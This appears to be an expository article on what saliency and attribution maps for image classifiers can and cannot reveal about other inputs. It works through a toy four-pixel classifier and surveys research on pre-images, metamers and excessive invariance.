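# What Saliency and Attribution Methods Cannot Show About a Classifier's Behaviour on Other Inputs

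## What saliency and attribution methods compute

Saliency and attribution methods are techniques for explaining what a machine-learning model did with a single input. For example, if a neural network has classified a photograph as a dog, the method assigns each pixel or patch of pixels a number for its contribution to that result. These numbers, displayed as a heat map over the photograph, form an attribution map, also called a saliency map when the input is an image.

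Researchers developed these methods because deep neural networks classify images well, but nobody can tell from their millions of adjustable weights why a given image got a given label. The methods have since spread far beyond photographs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) lists applications in clinical trials, intensive-care alerts and cancer diagnosis. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) cites the debate over whether European law entitles people to an explanation when an automated system rejects their loan or job application, and describes methods of this family as the most prominent way to produce one.

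### The classifier as a function

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), one for the brightness of each pixel (or three per pixel for a colour image), and returns a score, or logit, for each class. The classifier picks the class with the highest score. Attribution methods deal with one class at a time, so f(x) here is the score of the class in question. With only two classes, a single score is enough. The label is positive if f(x) is above 0 and negative otherwise.

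Developers judge a classifier on a test set, a collection of labelled images kept out of training. The test set usually supplies the known examples, meaning the inputs an examiner already has and computes explanations for. It contains very few of the inputs that f can score. Even for grey images of just four pixels, each with 256 possible levels, there are about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and f assigns a score to every one, including images nobody has ever photographed.

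An instance-level explanation, also called a local explanation, concerns the classifier's output on one input. A description of the whole function would let a reader work out the output on any input. For a linear classifier, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b, the explanation and the description are nearly the same, because each pixel has the same weight in every image. Deep networks have no fixed weight per pixel. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, warn that an explanation can be faithful to a model near one input but not elsewhere, because features that matter overall may not matter locally, and vice versa.

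Every attribution method therefore requires a choice of which values of f to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sorts the methods by choices such as what an absent feature means, what to compare the input with, and which perturbed inputs count as its neighbourhood. Each of these is in effect a choice of which inputs to give the classifier.

### The gradient and Grad-CAM

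Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, carried the idea of a weight per pixel over to deep networks. Near a given image x they approximate the network by a linear function:

f(z) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · (z − x), for images z close to x.

The gradient ∇f(x) contains one entry per pixel, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly and all others stay fixed. Simonyan and his co-authors used the absolute value of each entry as the pixel's saliency. For colour images, they kept the largest absolute value across the three channels. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map, using the same routine that computes weight updates in training. The gradient depends only on the values of f in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of x.

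Grad-CAM also works from a single image, but stops the backward pass earlier. A convolutional network applies small filters to the image in successive layers, and each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid recording where in the image it responded. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the gradient of the class score with respect to the feature maps A¹, A², … of the last convolutional layer. They average it over each grid to get a weight aₖ, and combine the grids:

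map = max(0, Σₖ aₖAᵏ).

The maximum removes the regions that count against the class. In the networks studied, the result was a 14 by 14 grid that was stretched to the size of the photograph, so it marks regions and cannot resolve single pixels.

### Integrated Gradients

The gradient with respect to a feature can be zero at an input even when that feature contributed a lot to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of the one-variable function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there as x increases. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1.

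Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, requires a baseline x′: a reference input with which to compare the explained one. For images they suggest a black picture, on the reasoning that people assign credit to a cause by imagining its absence, and that a black picture shows no objects. The method then follows the straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the gradient on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

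The method fades the image in from black and measures at each stage how strongly the score responds to pixel i. It then averages these responses and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change in value. In the one-variable example, the response is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the attribution of x is 2 × ½ = 1. The attributions of all pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

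A computer approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. All of the evaluations lie on the line segment between the baseline and the input. With a black baseline and a photograph as input, every point between them is a dimmer version of that photograph.

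### SHAP and LIME

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. A player's Shapley value is the average amount the payout rises when that player joins, taken over all possible orders of joining. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies this rule with features as the players and the model's score as the payout.

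A classifier needs a value for every pixel, however, so "not yet joined" has to mean something. In the widely used interventional version, an absent pixel takes its value from other images, often ones drawn from the training data. These serve as the baseline, which here is a set of inputs. For a group S of pixels, let v(S) be the average score over copies of x in which the pixels in S keep their values while the others come from a background image. The attribution of pixel i is then

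φᵢ(x) = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all groups S that leave out pixel i. The factor in front is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. Lundberg and Lee themselves start from a slightly different v(S), the expected score given the values in S, and reach the interventional version by assuming that features are independent. When they are not, the two versions can give different attributions.

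SHAP evaluates the classifier on images that keep a group of pixels from x and replace the rest. Four pixels can be grouped in 16 ways, but a photograph has far too many possible groups to evaluate them all, so in practice the software samples them.

Two attribution methods can correctly compute different quantities for the same input and baseline because they evaluate the function at different points. Take f = min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), an example from Sundararajan and colleagues. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from baseline to input, where x₁ is the smaller variable, so it attributes the entire increase of 1 to x₁. The Shapley rule changes one variable at a time and averages over both orders. Whichever variable changes last produces the whole increase, so each gets one half.

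LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, also uses masked copies. It divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random selections of them, and records the classifier's output on each copy. It then fits a linear function to those outputs, with one coefficient per patch, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficients are the explanation. Since the masks can only show or hide a patch, the coefficients cannot represent some properties that a classifier may use. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which no selection of patches could explain.

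### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a prediction with a rule instead of a set of scores. The rule, called an anchor, is a condition that the explained input satisfies and that nearly guarantees the same label for other inputs satisfying it. For example, a classifier of film reviews almost always predicted a positive label when a sentence contained the words "not" and "bad", regardless of the other words.

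The rule's precision is the probability that an input satisfying it gets the same label as the explained input, and its coverage is the probability that an input satisfies it. Both probabilities are for inputs drawn from the distribution that the method samples. Ribeiro and colleagues required a precision of at least 0.95 and preferred rules with larger coverage.

For a table of numerical features, a rule such as "x₁ at most 0.4 and x₂ at least 0.6" defines a box around the input, and the method evaluates the classifier on samples from inside it. For photographs, the method keeps certain patches and replaces the rest with another picture. One network still classified the image as a beagle when the dog's face appeared on strange backgrounds.

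### A classifier with four pixels

A very small classifier is enough to show what follows from these choices. It has four pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the score

f(x) = x₁ − x₂ + 30 · max(0, x₄ − 0.9).

The label is positive if the score is above 0. In every test image, x₄ is at most 0.5, so the last term is zero and the classifier behaves exactly like the simpler g(x) = x₁ − x₂.

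The test image (1, 0, 0.5, 0) scores 1 and gets a positive label. The table gives its attributions under four methods. The SHAP values are calculated with the test images as background, assuming that x₁ and x₂ average 0.5 across them. The LIME values are calculated with each pixel as its own patch, grey at 0.5, and no limit on the number of coefficients.

| Method | Compared with | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
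|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | nothing | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | black image | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP | test images | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME | grey patches | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | white image | 0 | 1 | 0 | −3 |

The first four rows are the same as g would have produced. They are also accurate, since the fourth pixel had no effect on the output for this image. The gradient depends only on how the classifier behaves in the immediate surroundings of x. On the path from black, x₄ stays at 0, and in the mixed and masked copies it never exceeds 0.5. The same holds for every other image in the test set, so an examiner could compute all of these maps for the whole set and find no difference between f and g.

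The two classifiers nevertheless disagree badly on other images. The image (0, 1, 0, 1) scores 0 − 1 + 30 × 0.1 = 2 under f, which labels it positive, and −1 under g, which labels it negative. Once x₄ is above about 0.934, f labels every image positive, whatever the other three pixels are. The gradient of f at (0, 1, 0, 1) is (1, −1, 0, 30), so a gradient map of that image would reveal the fourth pixel's influence, but only someone who already had the image could make the map.

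Anchors can also fail in this region. Suppose the examiner asks why (0, 1, 0, 0) got a negative label and receives the rule "x₁ at most 0.4 and x₂ at least 0.6". The rule has a precision of 1 on samples from the test set, but the image (0, 1, 0, 1) also satisfies it and has a positive label. If the method had sampled uniformly from all possible four-pixel images, the precision would have been 0.92, below the usual threshold of 0.95, and the search would have had to add a condition.

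The last row of the table is an exception. With a white baseline, the path starts at (1, 1, 1, 1), where the hidden term equals 3, and x₄ falls from 1 to 0 on the way to the explained image. The score responds to x₄ at a rate of 30 for the first tenth of the path, which averages to 3 over the whole path. Multiplying by the change in x₄, −1, gives an attribution of −3. For the simpler classifier g, the attribution would be zero. A map of an ordinary test image can therefore reflect behaviour that no test image displays, provided the method evaluates the classifier where that behaviour occurs. The same is true of SHAP. If one background image in a hundred were white, x₄ would receive −0.03.

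This result is largely luck. If the last term were 30 · max(0, x₄ − x₃ − 0.9), it would be active only when the fourth pixel is bright and the third is dark. The image (0, 1, 0, 1) would still score 2. But both pixels are bright in a white baseline, so the path would no longer enter the region where the term is active, and the attribution to x₄ would return to zero.

There is also no agreed baseline. The online article *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* treats the baseline as a setting the user has to choose, and questions whether black is the natural choice for images. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) reviews black images, several kinds of noise, blurred copies and points on the classifier's decision boundary, and cites a comparison that found no optimal choice among the baselines it tested. On 500 ImageNet photographs,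 *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports quality scores for Integrated Gradients of 0.16 with an all-zero baseline, 0.27 with the average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tries twelve baselines on a variant of the method and finds that their effects depend on the network. These comparisons score the maps of the images tested, so a baseline could do well in them without its paths ever crossing a region like the one above x₄ = 0.9.

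### From known examples to other inputs

People often want these maps to explain more than one image's label. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trust in a single prediction from trust in a model, and propose to establish trust in a model by explaining a few well-chosen predictions. Their procedure selects inputs from an available set so that the explanations together cover the most important features. Its stated purpose is to judge how a model will behave after release, when data may differ from the test set.

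"Why Should I Trust You?" gives evidence that explanations of a few predictions can help people judge how a classifier will do on other inputs. One of its classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but only 57% on web pages about the same subjects. It had learned from words such as "Posting", part of the message headers, which appeared in 22% of the training posts and almost always in the atheist ones. A cleaned-up version scored lower on the posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69%). Volunteers with no training in machine learning saw explanations of a few posts and could mostly tell which version would do better in the real world, even though the other version had higher test accuracy.

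In a second experiment, the same researchers deliberately built a bad classifier, which distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the model at first. After seeing the explanations, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

Selvaraju and colleagues reported a similar case when they introduced Grad-CAM. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM maps showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. After they added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%, compared with 82% for the original network.

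In all three cases, the misleading feature was visible in the examples people inspected: the snow in the photographs, the headers in the posts, and the doctors' faces. These successes make it reasonable to expect that maps of known examples will reveal how a model behaves on others, and Ribeiro and colleagues placed predicting a model's behaviour on unseen inputs at the core of interpretability. Unlike the misleading features in those cases, the toy classifier's bright fourth pixel does not appear in any test image.

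What can we learn from attribution maps computed on known examples about inputs nobody has looked at? The question matters most for inputs that get the same label as a familiar one for an entirely different reason, as (0, 1, 0, 1) does. Inputs with the same label belong to the same pre-image, the set of all inputs for which a function gives the same output. A classifier with a handful of labels therefore sorts every possible image into a handful of pre-images.

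## The inputs a classifier cannot tell apart

Whether two images share a pre-image depends on which output has to match. A network computes its scores in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activations. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three levels of match: two images can produce the same activations at some layer, the same scores for all classes, or only the same label.

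Each of these sets lies inside the next. When two images produce the same activations at a layer, all later layers receive identical numbers, so the scores agree, and when the scores agree, so does the label. The reverse does not hold, since images with the same label usually have different scores. (One of the two inclusion signs in the paper's own definition points the wrong way.)

The four-pixel classifier, f(x) = x₁ − x₂ + 30 · max(0, x₄ − 0.9), has all three levels if it first computes the activations a = x₁ − x₂ and b = max(0, x₄ − 0.9) and then the score a + 30b. The test image (1, 0, 0.5, 0) has a = 1 and b = 0, so it scores 1. An image has the same activations if its first pixel is white, its second is black and its fourth is no brighter than 0.9. Many more images have the same score. For example, (0, 1, x₃, 0.967) has a = −1 and b ≈ 0.067, and scores −1 + 2 = 1 for any x₃. For any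 values of the first three pixels, some brightness of the fourth between 0.9 and 0.967 makes the score exactly 1. The image (0, 1, 0, 1), which scores 2, shares only its label with the test image.

### Too sensitive and too invariant

A classifier is invariant to a change in the input if its output stays the same. It must be invariant to many changes to work at all, because a picture of a dog should get the same label when the dog moves to the left or the light fades. Invariance becomes a fault when it extends to changes in meaningful content, such as replacing the dog with a goose.

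The better-known fault is the opposite one. Researchers have found that tiny changes to a photograph, often too small for a person to notice, can flip a network's label. Such inputs are known as adversarial examples, and they show that the classifier is too sensitive to something trivial. Jacobsen and his co-authors describe a complementary kind, the invariance-based adversarial example. Let D(x) be the classifier's label and o(x) the true label, which in practice means the label a person would give. An invariance-based adversarial example for x is an input x* with

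D(x*) = D(x) but o(x*) ≠ o(x).

The same mistake can make a classifier look too sensitive or too invariant, depending on which image it is compared with. Suppose people would label a four-pixel image positive exactly when the first pixel is brighter than the second. The classifier gets (0, 1, 0.5, 0.967) wrong. This image differs from (0, 1, 0.5, 0), which the classifier gets right, in only one irrelevant pixel, so the classifier looks too sensitive. Compared with (1, 0, 0.5, 0), the two pixels that matter have swapped values but the score is the same, so the classifier looks too invariant. Attribution maps start from known images that the classifier usually gets right. The second comparison is the relevant one for someone who wants to know which other inputs get the same result as such an image.

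### Counting the directions

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, consists of 150,528 numbers. A network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, reduces them to 1,000 scores. A small change v to the photograph changes the scores by approximately Jv, where J is a 1,000 by 150,528 matrix of partial derivatives. The rank r of J is at most 1,000, so by the rank–nullity theorem the changes with Jv = 0 form a space of dimension 150,528 − r, which is at least 149,528. To a first approximation, small changes in this space leave all the scores unchanged. At a typical point, where the rank is constant nearby, the set of nearby images with exactly the same scores also has dimension 150,528 − r.

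In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) do the same calculation for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. For images, the number of directions left depends on what is fixed. Fixing only one score leaves 150,527 directions wherever the gradient is not zero, while fixing only the label leaves all 150,528, because a small enough change in any direction keeps an image on the same side of the decision boundary.

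A perfect classifier with 1,000 scores would have just as many free directions, and all of them could lead to other pictures of the same dog, so these numbers are not evidence of a fault. The count is the number of independent directions in which an image can change without changing the scores. It takes experiments to find out what the resulting images look like.

### Why a map of one member does not list the others

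The gradient map contains some information about the pre-image. To first order, a small change to x does not affect the score if it is perpendicular to the gradient, so the gradient at x shows the directions in which the set of inputs with the same score extends from x. It does not show how far the set extends or where it goes. At (1, 0, 0.5, 0) the gradient is (1, −1, 0, 0), which implies that the third and fourth pixels can change without affecting the score. For the fourth pixel, this is true only up to 0.9.

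The simpler classifier g(x) = x₁ − x₂ has the same maps as f at (1, 0, 0.5, 0) under the four methods compared earlier, unless the baseline is a white image. But an image scores 1 under g only if its first pixel is white and its second black, whereas under f every setting of the first three pixels occurs in some image that scores 1. Because f and g have the same maps but different pre-images, no way of reading those maps could recover the pre-image.

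A map also shows only one way of reaching a score. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0, 0, 0) for the test image and (0, −1, 0, 2) for the input (0, 1, 0.5, 0.967). Both maps are correct and each adds up to 1, but no position is nonzero in both.

### Putting one image's scores under another image's content

The members of a pre-image are hard to list in an ordinary network because its layers discard information and cannot simply be run backwards. Jacobsen and his co-authors built an image classifier that discards nothing until the last step. Their "fully invertible RevNet" turns an image of d numbers into another list of d numbers, and each such list corresponds to exactly one input. The first C numbers are the scores of the C classes, and the remaining d − C numbers do not affect the label. On ImageNet the network mislabelled 29.5% of the validation photographs, about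 as many as the widely used networks VGG-19 (28.7%) and ResNet-18 (30.4%).

With such a network, the researchers can find inputs with equal scores through a procedure they call metameric sampling. They run image A through the network and keep its scores, then run image B through it and keep the remaining output numbers. They join the two parts and run the network backwards, which produces an image with exactly the scores of A. For both handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, the new image looked like B, so the scores did not capture what people see in a picture. For the ImageNet photographs, all 1,000 scores stayed the same.

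The method does not guarantee natural images. It would if the scores and the remaining numbers were statistically independent, but in a trained network they are not. Some of the ImageNet samples had coloured artefacts, but most looked enough like photographs for anyone to see what they depicted.

The researchers found a similar result on ResNet-152, a standard ImageNet classifier that is not invertible, using a slower method. They started from other images and adjusted the pixels over 3,000 steps to reduce the mean squared difference between each image's 1,000 scores and those of a chosen photograph. The scores matched only approximately this time, but the content of the adjusted images could again be quite different from that of the photograph.

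Training appears to be part of the cause. The usual objective, cross-entropy, trains a network to predict the label from the scores, and once a few features do that well, it does little to make the scores reflect others. In the digit network, the unused part of the output held nearly all the information needed to identify the digit. A second classifier trained on those unused numbers alone had a test error of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% error from the scores.

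When Jacobsen and his co-authors added a penalty for leaving such information unused, the second classifier's error rate rose to 27.7%, while the scores' error rate stayed at 0.38%. Moving through the pre-image then changed a digit's style but not which digit it was.

They also added a cue to the training images, a single pixel whose position identified the digit. A standard ResNet made no errors on the training images. When the pixel was removed, it mislabelled 74% of the test images, although the digits were as legible as before. An invertible network trained in the usual way mislabelled 57%, and one trained with the penalty mislabelled 35%. Excessive invariance is therefore not a necessary property of classifiers, though the penalty left much of it in place even for digits.

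### Training against small changes

A common remedy for oversensitivity is adversarial training, in which developers search for small changes that flip the label and train the network to keep the label despite them. Taken to its extreme, this could make invariance worse. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, point out that a classifier which returns the same label for every input is perfectly robust to small changes, and that the pre-image of that label is the entire input space. A less extreme example is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, depending on whether its value is above 0.5. Most small changes have no effect on this classifier's output. But a picture of a 1 can contain faint grey strokes that make it a 4 to any human reader, and the classifier erases these strokes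 before it assigns a label.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether this happens in trained networks, using MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test digits, they looked for a similar training image of a different digit, allowing slight rotations and shifts. They then moved each pixel of the test digit towards that image by at most 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand within the same limits. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. With a limit of 0.4, the automatic method succeeded for 37% of the images and the hand-made changes for 88%.

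The networks that were more robust to small changes did worse on these images. Among the successful automatic changes of up to 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new human label in 33% of cases, and one trained to withstand changes of that size agreed in none. The number of images is small, but agreement with people fell consistently as Tramèr and his co-authors trained networks against larger and larger changes. Even networks trained against changes of less than 0.1 did worse than the undefended one.

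They also examined a network whose developers had proved, for 87% of the test digits, that no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter the network's label. On the 100 automatically changed digits, the network returned the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. On the hand-made ones, its agreement with people fell to 12%. The proof is correct, but it covers every change up to that size, including some that turn one digit into another.

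No simple measure of size separates trivial changes from meaningful ones. Tramèr and his co-authors show a photograph of a goldfinch with the bird replaced by a pineapple, next to the original photograph with random noise added. The two changes are equally large when measured by the squared differences between pixels. A classifier that treats all changes of that size alike will therefore either miss the pineapple or react to the noise.

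The effect is easy to produce on MNIST because the digits are centred and tidy, with large gaps between classes. Tramèr and his co-authors chose MNIST because it was the only vision task on which anyone had achieved robustness to large changes. They expect the same trade-off on other tasks once such robustness is possible there. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

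### Walking from a goose to a terrier

*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) introduces Level Set Traversal, a method for exploring the pre-images of ordinary ImageNet networks. The user chooses a source photograph, such as a goose, and a target photograph from another class, such as a Scottish terrier. The aim is to move from the source to the target while keeping the network's confidence in the class "goose" high. Confidence here is the probability the network assigns to a class after converting its scores into numbers that add up to 1.

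Each step begins with the difference Δ = target − current image. Moving straight along Δ would at some point make the network stop classifying the image as a goose. The method therefore computes the gradient g of the training loss for "goose" at the current image, and removes from Δ the part that lies along it:

Δ⊥ = Δ − (Δ · g / ‖g‖²) g.

The method then moves the image by a hundredth of Δ⊥. A step of finite length can still lower the confidence, so the method also changes each pixel by up to 0.002 to raise it again. It repeats this up to 400 times, stopping early if the confidence falls more than 0.2 below that of the source. The procedure works because the image has 150,528 dimensions, so removing a single direction from Δ still lets it move most of the way to the target.

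Balasubramanian and his co-authors ran the method on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five targets each. For a standard ResNet-50, the final images differed from the target photographs by a root-mean-square error of 0.008, or about two of the 256 brightness levels, so people would see a terrier. The straight line from the source to the final image also lay in the goose region, with an average confidence of 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the source photographs. The method also worked on a vision transformer, a newer type of network, with an error of 0.011.

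The final image is an ordinary adversarial example, since a tiny change to the terrier photograph makes the network classify it as a goose. But the walk also connects this image to a real photograph of a goose. When the researchers made adversarial examples in the standard way and drew a line from each one to a real photograph of its newly assigned class, the network's confidence in that class fell to almost zero partway along the line. Confidence doesn't drop this way for images from Level Set Traversal, which exist for practically any target. The region that a network assigns to geese therefore appears to have an arm extending towards almost every photograph of anything else.

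Suppose we apply Integrated Gradients to the goose image and use the terrier-like image at the end of the walk as the baseline. The classifier's confidence is nearly the same for both images, so by completeness the attributions of the confidence add up to almost zero, even though the content of the picture has changed entirely.

For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the final images were further from their targets than for the standard network, with an error of 0.029, and sometimes contained visible traces of the source. But the regions between them were more uniform. Over triangles with the source photograph and two final images as corners, the average confidence was 0.83, compared with 0.56 for the standard network.

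### Metamers and human observers

In colour science, metamers are lights with different physical compositions that look the same to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an input that produces almost the same activations as a natural image at a chosen stage of the network. At late stages, matching activations is a much stricter requirement than matching the label, and an input that meets it also gets almost the same scores and the same label.

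To make a metamer, the researchers recorded a natural image's activations at the chosen stage, then adjusted random noise until its activations matched. They kept the result only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than those of two randomly chosen training images matched each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the original. Starting from noise matters for the interpretation because the search does not favour any particular content and is not designed to make the image look wrong to people.

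About twenty people per experiment sorted the metamers of ten image classifiers into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from early stages well, but their answers for the latest stages were close to chance. Most of these late-stage metamers looked like noise, yet the networks classified them as reliably as they classified natural photographs. The same happened with two speech-recognition networks, whose late-stage metamers sounded like noise, and with networks that had learned from images without labels. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not make the metamers easier for people to recognise.

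Adversarial training made the metamers of every vision network tested more recognisable, though never as recognisable as natural images. This is compatible with the digit experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, which appear to contradict it, because the two results concern different levels of the pre-image. They counted images that keep the label after a change of limited size. Training a network to keep its label enlarges that set by design, but the set of images with the same internal activations can shrink at the same time. Tramèr and colleagues also cite earlier work on robust networks in which it was hard to find two images with different true labels and nearly equal scores.

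Much of a network's invariance is specific to that network rather than required by the task. Feather and her co-authors tested each network's metamers on the other networks, which mostly failed to recognise those from the late stages of standard networks. Where other networks succeeded, people tended to succeed as well. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) adds further support with the finding that images matching the late layers of several networks at once can look natural and recognisable, whereas those matching a single network do not.

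In a much larger comparison, *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) found partial overlap. They used models that predict the responses of human visual cortex, built on 80 image networks from 15 architecture families, and made 9,000 metamers, each matched to all the models of one family. On a scale where 0 means no difference in predicted response and 1 is the average difference for two unrelated photographs, the remaining difference was 0.09 for models of the same family and 0.41 for models of other families. These models predict brain activity and do not assign labels, so the figures do not apply directly to classifiers, but they suggest that studying one network's pre-images is an unreliable way to learn about another's.

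### Going as far as possible

A metamer search stops once the activations match, and does not try to make the image differ from the original. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) presents Stretch-and-Squeeze (SnS), a method that makes the new image as different as possible from a reference image (the stretch) while keeping the score of one chosen class as close as possible to its original value (the squeeze). The search needs no gradients. An image generator turns lists of 4,096 numbers into pictures, and an evolutionary algorithm keeps and varies the lists whose pictures best meet both goals.

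The user can choose where to measure the difference. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, stretching the pixels mostly altered brightness and contrast. Stretching the activations of a middle layer altered texture and colour, and stretching those of a deep layer altered the viewpoint or the number of objects. A single search therefore cannot find all of a classifier's invariances, because what it finds depends on where the difference is measured.

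Tausani and his co-authors measured the distances for 77 classes, using as reference an artificial image that produced a high class score. Their stretched images lay on average 271 units away in pixel space, more than the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, and the score fell by 34%. When they instead looked for small changes that suppress the score, a change of 72 units was enough to suppress it completely. A much smaller change can therefore lower the score far more than a very large one. Because the score fell by 34%, the stretched images are only approximately in the pre-image. The method also constrains only one of the 1,000 class scores.

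In a test with 25 participants and 12 categories, people recognised the stretched images of the adversarially trained network more often than those of the standard one. This advantage shrank when the method stretched deeper layers, because the adversarially trained network's images became harder to recognise and the standard network's became easier. Metamers had not revealed this pattern, probably because they stay much closer to the original image.

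### Do such images matter if they are unnatural?

One could object that a hospital scanner will never produce a metamer made from noise, so the unusual members of a pre-image can safely go unexamined. The strength of this objection depends on the experiment, because the methods differ in what they hold fixed and in what their images look like.

| Method | Starts from | What stays the same | What people see |
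|---|---|---|---|
| Metameric sampling | Two images | All scores, exactly | The second image, sometimes with artefacts |
| Level Set Traversal | A photograph | Confidence in one class, within 0.2 | Almost exactly the target photograph |
| Model metamers | Random noise | Activations at one stage, very nearly | Mostly noise, for late stages |
| SnS | Random input to an image generator | One class score, roughly | Changed lighting, texture or pose |

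The objection is strongest against late-stage metamers. When a network classifies noise as a dog, we learn that its invariances differ from ours, but little about how it will classify the photographs it is given in use. The objection is weaker against Level Set Traversal, whose images are almost indistinguishable from real photographs. But the remaining difference of two brightness levels comes from an elaborate search, and a camera is very unlikely to reproduce it by accident.

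Natural examples are common, however, if the inputs only need to share a label. Any photograph that a classifier gets wrong belongs to the pre-image of a class whose members it does not resemble. Jacobsen and colleagues report that ResNet-50 mislabels 24.7% of the ImageNet validation photographs. Some of these have more than one reasonable label, but even when the network gets five guesses it misses 7.9%. Tramèr and his co-authors regard such cases as trivial because they study changes of limited size, but these are the most ordinary examples of what else receives the label "dog".

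A test set can also miss members of a pre-image that are legitimate inputs. The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues gives an example in which points in 500 dimensions lie on one of two spheres, with radius 1 or 1.3, and the task is to determine which. The classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores ten coordinates, and it still gets nearly 100% of the test points right. Enlarging those ten coordinates can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's output, so the classifier mislabels the new point.

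The new point lies exactly on the outer sphere, so it is within the task, but it is rare. The ten coordinates must hold about 42% of its squared length, whereas in a randomly drawn point they hold 2% on average. No test set of realistic size would include such a point, but a change in the data source might introduce one.

None of these experiments estimates how often a deployed classifier will receive a surprising member of a pre-image. That depends on the kinds of inputs it is given and whether someone is choosing them deliberately.

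### Human vision has metamers too

People also treat different inputs as the same. *MAME*, which explores human metamers by collecting observers' responses, defines metamers as physically different stimuli that a system, human or artificial, processes as equivalent. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), people view a scene and later a generated version of it. If they answer "same", the researchers infer that the generated version preserves what they had encoded and retained from the original. Any system that recognises things evidently has large pre-images, so it may seem unfair to criticise classifiers for having them.

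Feather and her co-authors consider the possibility that each person may have private invariances as strange as those of a network. Nobody would have found them, because the search requires access to all the internal workings of the system, which no one has for a brain. They cannot rule this out. Their main argument against it is that some changes to training and architecture substantially reduced their networks' private invariances. This shows that a recognition system can work with fewer of them, but it doesn't show that people lack them.

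The usefulness of an attribution map, though, depends less on whether human vision has blind spots than on whether they match the classifier's. A map that highlights a beagle's face describes only one image, so readers have to infer how the classifier treats others, presumably by thinking of other pictures in which they would see a beagle's face. If the classifier's invariances matched theirs, this would work rather well, and the map would in effect describe far more than one image. The metamer experiments are evidence that the match is poor, especially in the network's late stages, where it assigns a label.

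## What explanations of a finite sample rule out

The argument that a map of one picture settles nothing about other pictures has three premises:

1. An explanation depends on the classifier only through its behaviour at the inputs where the method evaluates it.
2. Many functions behave identically at those inputs and differently elsewhere.
3. Nothing else the examiner knows about the classifier excludes those functions.

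If all of this is true, the explanation leaves the classifier's outputs on other inputs open.

One such function is the four-pixel classifier f(x) = x₁ − x₂ + 30 · max(0, x₄ − 0.9), which has the same maps as g(x) = x₁ − x₂ on every test image unless the baseline is white.

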